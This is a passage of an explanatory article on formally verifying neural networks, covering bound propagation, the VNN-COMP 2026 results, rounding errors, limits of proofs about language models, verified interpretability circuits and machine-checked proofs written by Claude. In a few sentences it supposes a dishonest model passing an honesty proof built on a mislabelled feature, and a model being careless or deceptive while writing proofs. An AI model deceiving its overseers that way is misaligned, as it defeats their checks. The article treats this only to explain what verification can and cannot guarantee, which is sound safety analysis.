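For a lower limit there is some choice. Any line αz, with α between 0 and 1, is never above ReLU(z). Network A shows why the choice matters. It computes y = h1 − 2·h2, and if s stands for x1 + x2, then h1 is s and h2 is ReLU(s − 1). With both inputs between 0 and 1, s lies between 0 and 2, and

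y ≤ s − 2α(s − 1).

The bound is s when α is 0 and 2 − s when α is 1, and either can be as high as 2. When α is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the true maximum. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by following gradients, as training does for weights. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

In a deep network, the gaps between the linear bounds and the real outputs add up, so the verifier still has to split the problem into cases, using a method called branch and bound.

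1. The verifier computes a bound for the whole set of inputs. If the bound meets the requirement, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise it picks a neuron that could be on or off and makes one subproblem for each case.
3. It computes a tighter bound for each subproblem, using the fact that this neuron is now fixed, and drops any subproblem that meets the requirement.
4. It splits the others again, and continues until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

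Thirty undecided neurons give about a billion cases, and a bound that settles one subproblem after two splits removes a quarter of them at once. How much this helps depends on how tight the bounds are, so most of the research effort goes into tightening them.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The main track had 24 of these sets, containing 3,373 problems. Every tool ran on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem.

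α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 of them and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months by having Claude write the code. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without any splitting, settled 46%.

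| Problems | Weights in each network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
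| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have become much faster. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing two aircraft. When Katz's group first verified them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each problem.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems are easier because they let only a single pixel change. The transformers are tiny but harder, partly because attention multiplies activations together, which is hard to approximate with straight lines, and partly because the benchmark's designers removed the easiest problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That may be a real advance,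 but the designers also removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported everything as safe would have had the same score.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One set of problems used image classifiers trained this way. Among those tested with changes of up to 8/255 of each colour value's full range, the best labelled about 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that no such change would alter the label for only about 35%. With changes of up to 2/255, a similar network was right on 84% and provably right on 66%. Even for these networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

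### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats the network as exact mathematics, but computers round their results. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs. An output very close to the limit set by a requirement may therefore meet the requirement on one machine and break it on another.

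This caused trouble for the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the requirement as written while another found an input that broke only the loosened version, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to fit the stated set exactly, and they ran each one through a single fixed version of a standard program. If the output then missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer couldn't be used to penalise a rival that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle the borderline cases, because the reference program also rounds. An engineer can avoid most of the difficulty by proving a slightly stricter requirement, with a margin larger than any likely rounding error.

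Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. The organisers penalised one leading tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN received one such penalty, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers would like every tool to eventually write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

### From image classifiers to language models

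Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 60 times as many weights as VGG-16 and over 100,000 times as many as the largest of the small vision transformers. The leading assistants are probably much larger still, but their makers mostly don't publish the figures.

The closest thing to a proof about a language model's output is a result for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for showing that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, the method succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. This wasn't quite a proof, because the calculated error margins were too small in some tests. Doubling them removed every wrong result in 450 checks, which is good evidence that the doubled margins are wide enough but doesn't guarantee it. A change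 of 0.002 is also much too small to turn one word into another, so the result covers only the original prompt.

Proofs about text need a different sort of input set. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if the set is every text of up to n tokens, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs may have to try them all. A set with a compact symbolic description is easier to handle. For example, "the word 'transfer', then a number, then an account name" describes billions of texts in one line, and a verifier could use that structure to check many of them together.

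Another idea is to limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which would give some guarantee for every input. The same paper gives several reasons why this works poorly for language models. The limit applies to distances between lists of numbers, while people care about differences between texts. The limits also multiply from layer to layer, so if each of 60 layers can at most double a change, the guarantee for the whole network allows a change to grow 10¹⁸-fold. Layer limits strict enough to avoid this would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one word, which many tasks require.

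### Requirements that nobody can write down

Faster verifiers would not remove a harder difficulty, which is to say exactly what the network should do. For one photograph of a cat, this is easy. Let x⁰ be the list of its pixel values and ε the largest change allowed. The requirement is that

score of "cat" for x > score of every other label for x, whenever |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

With ε at 1/255, this statement covers every image that differs from the photograph by at most one step of brightness per pixel. It is exact, and a verifier can often prove or disprove it. But it covers only near copies of one photograph. A photograph of another cat is far outside the set, and nobody has a formula for all the images that show cats.

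Requirements are easier to state when the inputs mean something. In the aircraft networks, the inputs include distances and speeds, and the network gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The 2026 competition also included networks that estimate how many records in a database match a query. Some of their requirements compared two inputs, such as the requirement that a broader query must never get a smaller estimate.

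The sentence filters come closest to a requirement about what a chatbot should do. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, because European law requires a truthful answer. The problems' designers took a question such as "Are you a robot?", rephrased it many ways, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and required the filter to put every point in the box in the right class. Of the 1,080 boxes for this filter and a similar one for medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in 662.

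It is hard to say what either number means for users. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. Someone may also ask the same question in words that fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The language model that produces the 30 numbers is much larger than the filter, and the proof doesn't cover it. Even a perfect filter would only recognise the question, and the chatbot could still answer it falsely.

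To prove that a language model is honest, researchers would have to define "the model never asserts what it believes to be false" as a condition on numbers. They would have to specify which texts assert a given claim and which activations amount to believing that the claim is false. They could use a feature labelled "false statement" as a stand-in for the belief, but the proof would then be about that feature, and a dishonest model could pass if the label were wrong or incomplete. Any exact definition of honesty in terms of a model's internals therefore depends on explanations of those internals, which are still very hard to check.

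Helpfulness is no easier to define, since it depends on what the user wants, which may not be in the prompt. People can specify narrower rules, such as "never print this password" or "never delete a file without confirmation". But an ordinary program between the model and the outside world can enforce them, so there is little need to prove anything about the network.

### Circuits that provably match the network

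Verification can also support explanations. Most tests of a circuit try it on a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They copy the network and fix everything outside the circuit in the copy at constant values. They then feed the copy and the original the same input and treat the pair as one larger network, so an ordinary verifier can find an upper limit on the difference between the two outputs.

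Suppose someone proposes that network B subtracts x2 from x1. The circuit for this explanation is the first neuron alone, with the second fixed at 0. The difference between the network and the circuit is ReLU(x2 − x1). Interval arithmetic has shown that this is 0 for the noisy inputs in the earlier table, so the explanation is exactly right for all of them. If the inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference can reach 1, as it does for (0, 1), so the explanation fails over that range.

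Fixing the other neurons at 0 is somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit might match the network only because of that choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a further guarantee that the circuit gives nearly the right output whatever values the other neurons could take over a chosen region of inputs. In network B, the second neuron is always 0 for the noisy inputs, so the one-neuron circuit meets this guarantee too. If the region includes all inputs between 0 and 1, the second neuron can take any value up to 1, and the circuit no longer meets the guarantee.

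They also distinguish several meanings of "minimal", including the quasi-minimal circuits of Adolfi and colleagues. Their example uses XOR to combine six parts, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The duplicates cancel, leaving x2.

| Circuit | What the parts compute | Kind of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Parts 1 to 5 | x2, x1, x1, and x1 XOR x2 twice | Quasi-minimal: at least one part is essential |
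| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | x2, x1, x1 | Locally minimal: removing any one part breaks it, but removing parts 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Parts 2 and 4 | x1, and x1 XOR x2 | Subset-minimal: removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| Part 1 | x2 | Smallest possible |

The stronger kinds take more computation. For a network with 1,000 parts, a program can find a quasi-minimal circuit with about ten checks, whereas a locally minimal one may take up to a million, and each check is itself a verification problem. The last two rows also show that more than one explanation can be proved correct. Part 1 copies x2, while parts 2 and 4 recover it from two other quantities, and both circuits match the network perfectly.

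Hadad and colleagues tested their method on standard image networks from the verification literature, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Their circuits were much more robust than those found by ordinary sampling, some of which stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. This answers the objection that circuits may hold only for the examples someone tested. The method doesn't yet help with a vulnerability that appears for one prompt in a million, because that prompt is unlikely to lie in the small regions around the chosen examples.

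### Checking what the network produces

Proving something about a network's output is often easier than proving something about the network itself. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can test it, and the checker is a small program that people wrote and can study. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing such proofs, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

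These proofs can now be very large. In 2026 an Anthropic model produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in a 129-page paper in 1995. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the work took 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people, and the final version uses about 29,500 smaller theorems. At 13 million lines, the proof is too long for anyone to read carefully, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard could still say that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, because the checker had accepted it.

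A proof checker can have bugs too, so Lean users can run a proof through several independently written checkers. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between them reveal errors that no single checker would have caught.

The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", small programs that feed them many random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into precise requirements that no input up to a given size could cause a memory error. It then wrote proofs about the compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out, and a checker called Rocq verified them. If a proof failed because the library had a bug, Claude could repair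 the code and prove that the repaired version met the requirement.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totalling 180 million lines. An earlier landmark, the verification of a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. The proofs also led to the discovery of bugs that years of testing had missed. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report by RBC-Ukraine, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing would be very unlikely to produce such a case, but a proof has to cover it.

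The guarantees cover only the stated requirements, and only for single-threaded programs on one type of processor, running in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The blog kirancodes describes a failure outside such limits, in a Lean-verified program that compresses and unpacks files. The proofs didn't cover the code that reads a file's header. The program crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes, because it tried to allocate more memory than the computer had.

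A requirement can also be too weak. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The requirement should also say that the output contains the same items as the input. A person has to read the requirement to catch such an omission, as with the formal statement of a theorem. In Anthropic's project, the requirements came from existing tests, which left Claude less room to choose easy ones.

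This work certifies 123 libraries, but not Claude, the model that wrote them. Each proof covers every permitted input to one piece of code and does not involve Claude's weights. The next library Claude writes may be full of errors, so it needs its own proof. Because the proofs do not depend on the model, users of the libraries have the advantage of a guarantee that would be just as good if the model were careless or trying to deceive. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to extend the same protection to other kinds of output.

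Code that has been proved free of memory errors can still send a user's passwords to a stranger, unless the requirement used in the proof also forbids that. When an AI agent writes a proof, the proof doesn't cover the agent's other actions along the way, such as reading files or sending messages. And when a user asks an assistant whether to accept a job or confront a friend, there is no formal statement of a right answer for a proof checker to verify.
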